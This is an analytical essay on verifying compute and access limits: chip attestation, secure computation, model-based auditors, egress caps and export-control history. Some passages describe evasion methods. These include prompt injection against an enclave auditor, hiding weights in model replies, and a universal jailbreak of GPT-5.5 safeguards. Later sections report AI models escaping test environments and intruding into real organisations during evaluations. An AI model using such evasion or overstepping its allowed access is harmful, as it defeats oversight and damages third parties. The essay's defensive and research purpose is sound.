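Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means that a mechanism still requires engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that nobody has a clear plan for building it. These are the ratings most relevant to A and B:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
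| Inspecting sites in person | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with commercial technology | Near-term |
| Limits on cluster size through external infrastructure | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licences and off-switches in hardware | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEGs | Requires R&D |
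| Link limits built into chips | Speculative |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' keys | Speculative |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counting, and that it would then take four more years to be used widely enough.

The ratings for attestation are somewhat dated. One reason Ansari gives for caution is that confidential computing does not yet cover several accelerators at once, but Nvidia had described such coverage for Blackwell in August 2025, and Yin and Wang have since measured it. This progress makes attestation more practical for a cluster but does little to improve the more demanding rating, which depends on what an attacker with physical access to the hardware can do.

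### Attacks by whoever holds the chip

Cloud customers buy confidential computing mainly to protect against their hosting company's software. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's version should also withstand basic physical attacks, such as using a device to record traffic between the processor and the accelerator, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks".

In 2025, academic teams with physical access to servers broke the confidentiality of Intel and AMD enclaves and made forged attestation reports pass as genuine. Both companies responded that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. A should not accept that answer, although a cloud customer might, since a cloud provider has little to gain from attacking its own servers.

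*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study by researchers outside Nvidia, reconstructs how Nvidia's system starts up, attests itself and moves data. The researchers reported their security findings to Nvidia before publishing them. Yin and Wang draw on this work to explain that calculations run at nearly full speed because the accelerator controls access to its memory but does not encrypt it. The data there is therefore safe only as long as nobody gets past those access controls.

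Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will be robust. They criticise chip companies for not having leading outside experts attack their designs, and for leaving out the dedicated security modules that other industries use for secret keys. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. Commercial cheats mostly attack software, and properly signed firmware can stop many of them. A state could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive. This argument is weaker for a small cluster, where B could double its share by altering a hundred of the chips assigned to A and using them secretly. A would want seals, cameras and occasional inspections as well as signed reports, which fits Ansari's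 view that tampering should at least leave evidence.

### Trusting a chip that the other side made

A state that makes its own chips could hide a weakness in the design, and every chip from the production run would contain it. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than tampering with individual chips. Such a weakness could also be used against the limited party. If A's country made the accelerators, B might fear they contain a way to read its data or shut it down.

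Attestation does not resolve this, because the manufacturer supplies both the keys and the reference values. Intel describes an arrangement in which its own service checks the main processor and Nvidia's service checks the accelerator. The parties can also run Nvidia's checking software on their own computers, but they still rely on Nvidia's certificates.

FlexHEGs reduce the problem to the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest several safeguards for it. The parties could publish its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. If the cluster had 1,000 guarantee processors and B had altered 100, a scan of 50 would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one altered processor. If B had altered only ten, the chance would be about 40 per cent. The scans would also have to be detailed enough to show the change.

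The parties could also use chips whose circuits they can configure after manufacture, since it is harder to plant a useful flaw without knowing where each function will be. They could also install three processors from different manufacturers and act on the result that at least two agree on. This would protect against one dishonest manufacturer, although Petrie and Aarne warn that adding processors may give a compromised processor more opportunities to sabotage the accelerator.

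*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which ordinary hardware does the heavy computing and much simpler devices handle the security-critical tasks, such as hashing records and comparing results. This design avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust.

### The Lucid testbed

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the plan for the company's testbed, where a government-funded team attacks verification methods. The testbed adds verification equipment to two eight-H100 servers that continue to run real work. Lucid builds and repairs the system but does not see the attackers' plan in advance.

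The first tests cover where the computing takes place, how the chips are used and which model they have loaded. To check how the chips are used, a separate device compares the operator's signed list of jobs with power and network readings. To check which model is loaded, the main processor and accelerators attest to the software and the model. The attackers will try to forge attestation reports, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes and tamper with the equipment. Lucid combines several kinds of evidence, so one successful forgery should not be enough to deceive the verifier.

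The project is due to run for 18 months. Amodo reported in summer 2026 that the testbed was operating, but Lucid has so far published a plan and targets but no results. One target is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. A 10 per cent error in the shared cluster's total would be as large as B's entire allotment, whereas the same percentage error on B's hundred chips alone would be about 1 per cent of the cluster, which A might accept. Lucid also warns that nobody has solved how to extend such a system from two servers to a hundred thousand accelerators, and that the system cannot detect work on undeclared machines.

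## Prototypes that limit what enters and leaves

Counters and licences inside a chip limit how much B can compute. An egress limit can also constrain B by restricting the information it can take away, whatever runs inside the machines. The same kind of limit can protect B during an audit. If the audit outputs only "yes" or "no", A learns whether B complied and almost nothing else about B's data.

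### Secure multi-party computation

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out who was richer without revealing their wealth. His question led to secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private data and learn nothing beyond the result.

Many of these protocols split each secret number into random-looking shares. Suppose A holds 30, B holds 12, and they want the sum. They keep only the last two digits of each result. A splits 30 into 83 and 47, which add up to 130, and sends B the 47. B splits 12 into 71 and 41, which add up to 112, and sends A the 71. A adds 83 and 71 and gets 54, while B adds 47 and 41 and gets 88. They exchange these totals, which add up to 142, so the answer is 42.

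Neither party learns anything from the single share it receives. But A can subtract its own number, 30, from the result, 42, and find that B's number is 12. The protocol hides everything except the result, so the parties also have to choose a result that reveals little, such as which number is larger.

Addition takes little work because each party can add its own shares. Multiplying two secret numbers takes extra messages, and language models also need functions such as the exponential, which take many rounds of messages. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run such models on encrypted or secret-shared data. The largest fully protected model that uses every parameter for every token had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024.

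The fastest system took 23 to 38 seconds per token on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and its parties exchanged 12 to 19 gigabytes per token. Das and colleagues project about two minutes per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, after the parties have received 1.4 terabytes of prepared random data. At that speed, one installation would produce about 22,500 tokens in thirty days, whereas B's allowance covers 1.3 trillion. *EncFormer* (2026) reports that encrypted runs of much smaller models were about 30,000 times slower than ordinary ones.

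Most of the 62 systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol, even if they try to learn more from the messages. B might not follow it, and protecting against active cheating adds overhead. For A and B, multi-party computation is therefore better suited to small calculations. For example, it could check whether B's declared total exceeds 2.6 × 10^23 operations without revealing the total, although B could still enter a false number.

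### A model as the trusted third party

The parties would not need such protocols if they had a referee whom both trusted with their secrets. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to a capable AI model in a constrained environment. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, the form of the inputs and the permitted outputs. For the millionaires, the inputs would be two whole numbers and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second".

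A model can also answer questions that are hard to write as a formula. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database and is allowed to answer only "YES" or "NO".

The guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it depends on how the model behaves. The model must retain nothing between uses, information must flow only along agreed routes that the parties can verify, and the model must be both trustworthy and able to do the task. Shumailov and colleagues note that H100 and H200 chips have no mechanism to ensure that nothing is retained, so operators might have to switch the power off and on between uses.

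In another test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, had to do a referee's work. It was given small networks of coloured points and asked whether any two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time, though much stronger models exist now. It did better when it wrote a program to do the check, so a referee could use a model to interpret documents and ordinary code for exact steps.

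An isolated model can still leak a secret by repeating it in an answer. To address this, Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, trained a model to resist requests for designated secrets, ran it in an enclave (a trusted execution environment), and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that would reveal a secret. They report negligible leakage across three applications and a drop of less than six percentage points in the model's performance on other tasks. Free-text answers still leave more room for leaks than answers limited to "YES" or "NO".

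### The auditor in a box

A 2026 prototype called the auditor in a box turns the idea into a procedure for audits.

1. The parties write a plan that lists the inputs, every step (program code or a prompt to a model) and the outputs. Both sign it.
2. An enclave loads the plan and an open model, and remote attestation shows both parties that the agreed software is running.
3. Each party encrypts its data so that only the enclave can read it, and sends it in.
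4. The enclave carries out the steps. Ordinary code then checks the output and releases it only in the agreed form, which can be a single bit.

Fixed code controls the last step, so the one-bit limit holds even if somebody manipulates the model. A and B could sign a plan to check once a week whether B's logs show any training. With four answers a month, A would learn at most four bits about B's data, whereas an ordinary check of sampled requests could expose whole prompts.

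A single bit can still leak information. If A supplied a secret model as the auditor, the model could raise a false alarm whenever B's logs mentioned a technique that interested A. One remedy is to use five models from different developers and release only the majority's answer.

The appeals process deals with honest mistakes. If the auditor flags B wrongly, evidence that would clear B should exist. B has a fixed time to supply more context or propose a follow-up question, and the enclave evaluates the appeal under prompts that both parties have signed. A public ledger records every appeal, including failed ones, so others could see if B kept rewording its evidence until an appeal passed. For successful appeals, the ledger also includes a few words about what changed. These words leave the enclave too, so the parties should count them towards the egress limit.

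Both parties have to trust the enclave's hardware and its attestation, which have the weaknesses already described for chips in B's building. They also have to trust the model to classify ordinary data correctly. B might hide an instruction in its logs to answer "no violation" (prompt injection). Since the model is open, B can test injections on its own copy until one works. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but B would then find it more difficult to trust the model.

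The auditor also checks only the data it receives, so B could omit incriminating logs. The designers therefore want a human auditor to return periodically and confirm that the enclave is still connected to the real systems. Their prototype runs example plans from start to finish on real enclave hardware, and they are looking for people who want to try it on a problem they care about.

### A double-blind evaluation

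Google has tested a related arrangement in which both sides had real secrets. Outside evaluators want to hide their test questions from an AI company, because a model trained on the questions will get an inflated score. The company wants to hide its model's weights. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind and its partners had found a way to hide both.

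Google DeepMind supplied the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, brought unused questions from a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. In a separate evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator saw the weights, and that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the replies. OpenMined's earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

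*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which the model ran in an enclave with one H100 in Google's cloud. OpenMined's software, PySyft, is designed to run code only after both sides have approved it. A party may hide parts of its code if the software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

AVERI then decrypted the model's replies, and its staff graded them. The pilot therefore controlled who saw the information, but it did not limit the output to a few bits, which the auditor in a box can do.

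Two gaps matter for a party that distrusts its host. First, Gemini depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Enclaves are supposed to protect users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here Google was the cloud provider, the model's owner and the party the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from. A would face a similar conflict of interest if B ran both the building and the attestation service.

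Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now hold such evaluations back more than the cost of computing does.

### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a traffic recorder, the Secure Gateway Device, that would control what leaves a whole data centre, rather than just one computation as an enclave does. Engineers would place one on every link between the cluster and the outside world.

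The device hashes all data passing through it and sends only the hashes to the verifier, A, which can later pick some at random for replay. The paper suggests hashing at least ten tokens together so that A cannot guess the contents.

B needs to know that the device sends A nothing except hashes, and A needs to know that B has not altered them. Optical splitters meet both needs. A splitter passively diverts part of the light in a fibre into a second fibre, so whoever holds the second fibre sees an exact copy of the traffic. B watches a copy of everything the device sends to A. B also controls a unit that evens out the timing of the hashes, and A watches a copy of that unit's output. The parties therefore don't need a processor that both trust.

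Hashing alone would not stop B from hiding messages in the traffic, because the sender of a network packet can freely choose some of the values in its header. For example, a sender who chooses between port numbers 5000 and 5001 passes one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections per second. The device overwrites these fields with random values. To stop either side from choosing the values, each first commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them.

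The gaps between packets can also carry a message, so the device holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. It would also fix their order and the number of packets each connection sends per interval.

These measures stop results from leaving the cluster, but B could still secretly train a forbidden model inside it without sending any of the model through the device. The design also assumes that no other route out exists. B's staff could carry out a disk or hide a radio transmitter, so A would also need guards and cameras. The device does not limit secret messages coming in, either. Nobody has built it yet, but the paper estimates that a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

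### Hidden messages in a model's replies

The largest remaining channel is the text of the replies, which the device cannot rewrite without changing the service. When a model could plausibly write either "river" or "stream", a dishonest server can send one bit by choosing between them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls the server and tries to smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them in its replies. The proposed defence is to replay a random sample of logged replies with the Token-DiFR test, which accepts only the expected token and a few others that rounding could explain. If n tokens would pass at some position, the server can send at most log₂ n bits by choosing among them.

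One Qwen model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so without any check each token can carry about 17 bits. In tests on ordinary chat prompts, the check cut this to under 0.1 bits per token, less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity. At that rate, an attacker who could have stolen a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days.

This limit counts every token that the verifier would accept, so nobody has to guess the attacker's code. But the limit varies with the prompts. Only about 2 per cent of tokens in the experiments had more than one plausible value, and Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts that raise this share. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the logs or predict which replies the verifier will rerun. If a model reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, the rerun will match and the verifier won't detect the leak.

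*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that at 0.1 bits per token, 200,000 chips writing at full speed could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. B's operation is far smaller. If all 1.3 trillion of its monthly tokens were replies, they could hide at most 1.3 × 10^11 bits, or about 16 gigabytes. The named model takes up 50 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so smuggling it out would take at least three months. A and B could reduce the leak further by fixing the hardware and software so that honest reruns match exactly.

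### How long a model takes to leave

An egress limit protects weights well because they are so large. The time needed to copy a model is

time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

A model with 10^12 parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 × 10^12 bits. Sending it out at 1 megabit per second takes 4 million seconds, or 46 days. The table compares this model with B's 100-billion-parameter model and with a reply of 1,000 tokens at 17 bits each.

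| Cap on outgoing data | 10^12 parameters | B's model | 1,000-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 67 minutes | 7 minutes | 17 microseconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 46 days | 4.6 days | 0.02 seconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | 127 years | 13 years | 17 seconds |

The essay *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* makes this argument for AI companies that fear theft. Stealing a model requires moving far more data than stealing emails or source code. The method works only if a company's normal outgoing traffic is not much larger than its model, which the essay treats as a core assumption. Suppose each customer session leaks 128 bytes of a 640-gigabyte model. With 10 million sessions a month, the theft takes about 42 years, but with a billion sessions a month it takes five months. The cap must therefore apply to total traffic, since limits on individual sessions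 would not stop a thief who spreads the theft across many of them.

Thieves can also compress the weights to steal them faster. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that companies compress a model only as far as it will still run quickly, while a thief can compress it further by accepting slow decompression and repairing some of the damage with more training. If a thief got the trillion-parameter model down to 1 bit per parameter, the theft would take 12 days instead of 46, or 32 years instead of 127.

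### The value of a few bits

An egress limit does little to restrict ordinary answers. By the same arithmetic, a cap of 1 kilobit per second would keep B from copying the named model for 13 years, but would let out about 150 million tokens of text every month. To limit what B gains from using the model, A would need a cap many thousands of times tighter.

Even a very tight cap does not limit how much computing goes into each bit. Suppose B secretly tests a billion candidate molecules to find the one that works best. That molecule's number fits in 30 bits, whether the search took an hour or used the whole cluster for a month. A stolen password or encryption key is similarly short.

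A few bits from a better model don't always help much. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) measured how much Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, improved with yes-or-no answers from the larger Claude Opus 4.5. On school mathematics problems that were not easy for Haiku, it scored 26.7 per cent with ten answers and 30.8 per cent with a hundred. Matching runs without Opus scored 22.5 and 24.6 per cent. On 34 harder competition problems, the answers gave no clear benefit.

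Any k-bit message can raise B's chance of succeeding at a task by a factor of at most 2^k, because B could guess the bits at random and be right with probability 1/2^k. This factor is 2 for one bit and about a billion for 30 bits. If B can easily test answers, it can also try all 1,024 possible values of a ten-bit message, so receiving the message saves it at most 1,024 tests. Short messages are most valuable when B gets only one attempt or when each test is expensive, as with a new drug or weapon.

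Covert results of this size are very hard to block. Hardware failures sometimes cut replies short, and B could fake the moment of failure to send a message. The gateway paper estimates that 1,000 chips would suffer about 14 failures in thirty days, and that the point where an 8,000-token reply breaks off can carry 13 bits. That comes to about 190 bits a month, enough to identify the winners of six searches over a billion candidates each. To catch the hidden searches themselves, the paper therefore relies on separate checks of how the chips' time is used.

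## Cases of limits in force: exported computers, restricted chips and tiered AI services

Most of the methods described so far exist only as papers, prototypes or laboratory tests. Governments and companies have enforced simpler limits on exported computers, chips and AI models since the 1980s, and records of some cases show who checked the limit and how it failed.

### The Cray in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor reported in December 1986 that such a machine could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful machines needed more than 150. The supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. A cap on speed would hurt forecasting more than weapons design, because a ten-day forecast is nearly useless if it takes six days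 to compute, while a weapons designer can wait for results. The US government therefore had to limit who used the machine as well as how fast it was.

India first asked for the Cray XMP-24, which had two processors. The US government considered it too advanced to release, and in October 1987 India settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The next month, an Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). Inspectors can check a limit of this kind by counting processors.

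Limiting how the machine was used took more effort. It had arrived at India's weather forecasting centre in New Delhi by March 1989. Martin and Raghuram (1996) write in *Fray over Cray* that the United States imposed strict conditions, blocked its use for space and nuclear research, and kept it under direct American security until 1994.

There is some evidence that the limit on use held. In May 1992 Indian newspapers complained that aeronautical engineers could not use the Cray. One reported that the centre had turned away scientists who wanted it for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Stuart Auerbach described these reports in a 1993 article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), and wrote that Cray's managers cited them as proof that the safeguards worked. But Cray had been trying to sell India a second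 machine, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Engineers who openly ask for computer time are also the easiest violators to stop. A scientist at the centre who ran a weapons calculation under the name of weather research would have been much harder to catch.

### Users, logs and inspections

The American conditions grew out of the Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, which the United States negotiated in 1984 after Japan also learned to build supercomputers. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes the plan as a set of informal guidelines, with officials and manufacturers negotiating over exports.

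The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, later published standard terms in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. This version dates from after 2006, so the terms for the Indian Cray may have differed. Under the standard plan, the customer promised to use the computer only for approved activities, to admit only approved users, and not to upgrade it beyond its licensed speed without permission. Remote use also required permission. Software on the machine had to enforce usage limits and keep logs. Security staff had to arrange round-the-clock monitoring, inspect programs where necessary, remove any that broke the conditions, and make two years of usage records available for review.

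American officials could visit at short notice, analyse any program the customer had run, read current and archived logs, and check whether each user was acceptable. They could therefore learn far more than A would from hashes and a few replayed requests. The customer lost its privacy, since the inspectors could examine all of its programs. But the inspectors still depended on logs from a machine in the customer's building, and for most commercial customers BIS asked only for a signed certificate. In August 2026, a copy of the US export rules on CustomsMobile still contained the requirement for safeguard plans.

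Johnston considers the early controls effective until the mid to late 1980s. The machines were large and few, and they needed prolonged support from the manufacturer, so a buyer could hardly acquire or use one in secret. These advantages depended on the technology of the time and disappeared when engineers learned to reach similar speeds by linking many small computers. By 1993 the export threshold, set at 195 million operations per second, covered ordinary workstations. That year the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 million operations per second.

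### Sellers as checkers

In 1996 the US government relaxed the controls further and made exporters responsible for judging whether a sale needed a licence. The number of licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, describes how several American companies shipped high-performance computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences in 1997. The companies were supposed to screen their own customers, even though turning one away meant losing a sale.

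Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping such computers to countries of concern. It also required Commerce to check the computers after delivery. GAO found that Commerce had checked 104 (27 per cent) of the 390 computers exported in fiscal year 1998 that needed a check, and had reported every result as favourable.

If Commerce had picked the 104 at random, this would be fairly good evidence against widespread diversion. If buyers had moved ten of the 390 machines to forbidden places, a random sample of 104 would have had about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But officials may have visited the most accessible sites first. Visits also confirm a computer's location much more reliably than what it computed over the previous year.

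In 1998 GAO recommended that the government consider physically modifying exported computers so that buyers could not upgrade them beyond the permitted speed. The Commerce and Defense Departments studied a few other options but never examined this one.

### India's own supercomputers

India had also agreed to buy a second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Auerbach reports that American officials argued for two years about how to make sure nobody diverted it to weapons work, and that India gave up waiting in December 1992. The $10 million machine sat in Cray's factory, where engineers used it to test spare parts.

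By then the Indian government had spent the same amount developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. According to Auerbach, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. India could use it for any purpose, including nuclear research, and its developers sold machines to two research institutes in Russia.

The factor of 28 probably exaggerates the Param's practical value. One of the engineers who moved some of the weather centre's programs to it found the results inexact and the speed disappointing, though he had since joined Cray's parent company and the head of the Param project disputed his account. Gaps between peak and achieved speed also complicate compute accounting.

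Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, thought the policy had succeeded because it forced India to build what it would otherwise have bought. The refusal did delay India and cost it money. But the safeguards on the Cray covered only one known site, and India openly built others, so the safeguards did not limit its computing as a whole. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), an Indian study, finds that such policies work only when several countries jointly control the supply, the target cannot easily adapt, and no other partner will sell.

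### Nvidia's mining limiter

In February 2021 Nvidia tried to limit what buyers could do with its new RTX 3060 graphics card. People were buying Nvidia's cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers could not get them. Nvidia's software detected mining calculations on the RTX 3060 and roughly halved their speed. Nvidia later extended the limit to other cards. Nobody inspected the cards in use, so the limit depended entirely on the software, the firmware and the chip checking one another.

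Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the mining limit. Mining programs gradually recovered some of the lost speed, and by May 2022 they had recovered all of it.

The limiter therefore lasted about fifteen months, in full or in part. It was part of a consumer product with no outside verifier, and owners could experiment in private and see at once whether an attempt had worked. A limit in B's building would face some of the same risk if B could attack it repeatedly without anyone noticing, because B would need to succeed only once.

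### Locating exported AI chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these rules, relying mostly on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional visits abroad. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities had also hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments.

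Smugglers have nevertheless moved very large numbers of chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill 450 clusters the size of the one A and B share. The estimate is very uncertain, because researchers extrapolate from a little over ten known smuggling schemes. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report on the subject, says it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent of the smuggling is hidden. At 50 per cent, the true total is twice the known one, and at 90 per cent it is ten times as large.

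Feldgoise and his colleagues assessed ways to check where a chip is after export. They required each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location checks met all four requirements. Video inspections, mailed-in chips, inventory software, satellite positioning and inference from network connections each failed at least one.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply comes back after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. To make a chip in China seem to be in Singapore, a smuggler would need a device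 in or near Singapore to answer in its place. If the chip signs its replies, that device would also need the chip's secret key.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up suspicious results, and he says pings have serious limitations. He expects either method to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks the size of the deterrent effect cannot be known.

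No American law yet requires such checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, was still a proposal when CSET published the interview. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export, which might include periodic location checks, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, stresses that companies rather than the government would hold the location data. This protects customers' privacy, but it again lets the companies that sell the chips see the evidence first. However, the government may not have the staff to check locations itself. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS has so few resources that catching smugglers has been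 almost impossible.

Critics also doubt that the government could learn much from a chip's location. In an example from a Tech Policy Press commentary, a chip in Singapore would return the same ping whether it was serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

On the shared cluster, A could use pings to confirm that none of the 1,000 chips had gone abroad. A could not easily use them to tell whether a chip was in the agreed building or the one across the road, because an error of a tenth of a millisecond in the round-trip time corresponds to 10 kilometres. A would need seals or a nearby device to locate the chips more precisely, and other evidence to learn who was using them.

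### One model on two sets of terms

AI companies now limit access to some of their models' abilities. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

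OpenAI made a similar division when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model's safety report describes a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which companies and security researchers who verify their identity get help that OpenAI withholds from ordinary users. This help includes searching for software flaws on a large scale and combining several flaws into one attack.

OpenAI does the checking. A fast classifier first identifies conversations about cybersecurity. In those conversations, a second model assigns the reply to a risk category and blocks it if the risk is too high for a user outside the programme. OpenAI can also review an account's behaviour over time and restrict or ban it. Outsiders normally see only which of their own requests succeed.

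The UK AI Security Institute tested these safeguards. After six hours of work, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that made the model comply with every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI says that the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that its other outside testers had found and verified.

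Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the release is safe, though he acknowledges that the updated safeguards may be sound. His criticism is fair for the final version. The institute could not complete a fresh search for new jailbreaks, and blocking known ones is weaker evidence. Its test did still give outsiders valuable information, because OpenAI published a failure that customers could not easily have discovered themselves.

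Suppose a company serves one model to A with all its abilities and to B with the cybersecurity filters on. To confirm B's terms, A would need to know which model answers B, which filters B's requests pass through and how the company has set them. A cryptographic proof could identify the model, but it would not distinguish a Fable-like service from a Mythos-like one if both use the same parameters and differ only in their filters. Remote attestation could in principle verify the filters and their settings if the filters ran in a trusted execution environment and the signed report covered those settings.

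A can't check B's access by testing the service itself, because a refusal shows only the terms of A's own account. B could run the same test and pass on the result, but it might also have a second account with wider access, or reach the model through a customer with wider access. A would therefore want a signed record of each of B's requests, naming the account, the model and the filter settings, and a way to look for other accounts B controls. The company's identity checks matter as much as its filters, because they determine who gets the more permissive terms.

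### Audits of model substitution

Customers face a simpler version of this problem when they pay for one model and may be getting another. Researchers have audited commercial APIs for such substitutions without the providers' cooperation.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested services that offered Meta's open Llama models. They sent the same prompts to each service and to a copy of the original model that they ran themselves, and collected several replies to each prompt. A single reply proves little because a model's wording is partly random. But a compressed or altered model produces some wordings more or less often than the original, and a statistical test can detect this over many replies. Of the 31 services tested in the summer of 2024, 11 gave replies whose distribution differed from that of Meta's model.

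This result shows that customers often don't get exactly the advertised model, but it doesn't show that a third of providers cheat. A mismatch can come from compression to save money, a software bug or an undisclosed change of settings. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which an outsider can get for Llama but not for Claude or GPT.

Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well such audits work when a provider tries to evade them. They found that subtle compression is hard to detect from text alone, as is the use of a cheaper model for only some requests. Access to the probabilities the model assigned to each word made the audit stronger, but many providers don't reveal them. A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can also answer those with the real model.

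B could use such an audit as an easy first check that A had supplied the agreed model, if B had a reference copy or trusted someone who did. A mismatch would justify asking for replay or a cryptographic proof, but a match would be weaker evidence, particularly if A knew when the audit was happening.

### The missing isolation in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that a limit it had relied on for months was missing. The company measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. An outside company, Irregular, built some of the practice networks. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and their instructions stated that they had none.

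After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model had used an open internet connection to get into a real organisation's systems.

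In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. A second model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran. The third broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had noticed that the connection was open, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Everyone who might have reported the problem either assumed that the isolation was working or did not know to look for a failure.

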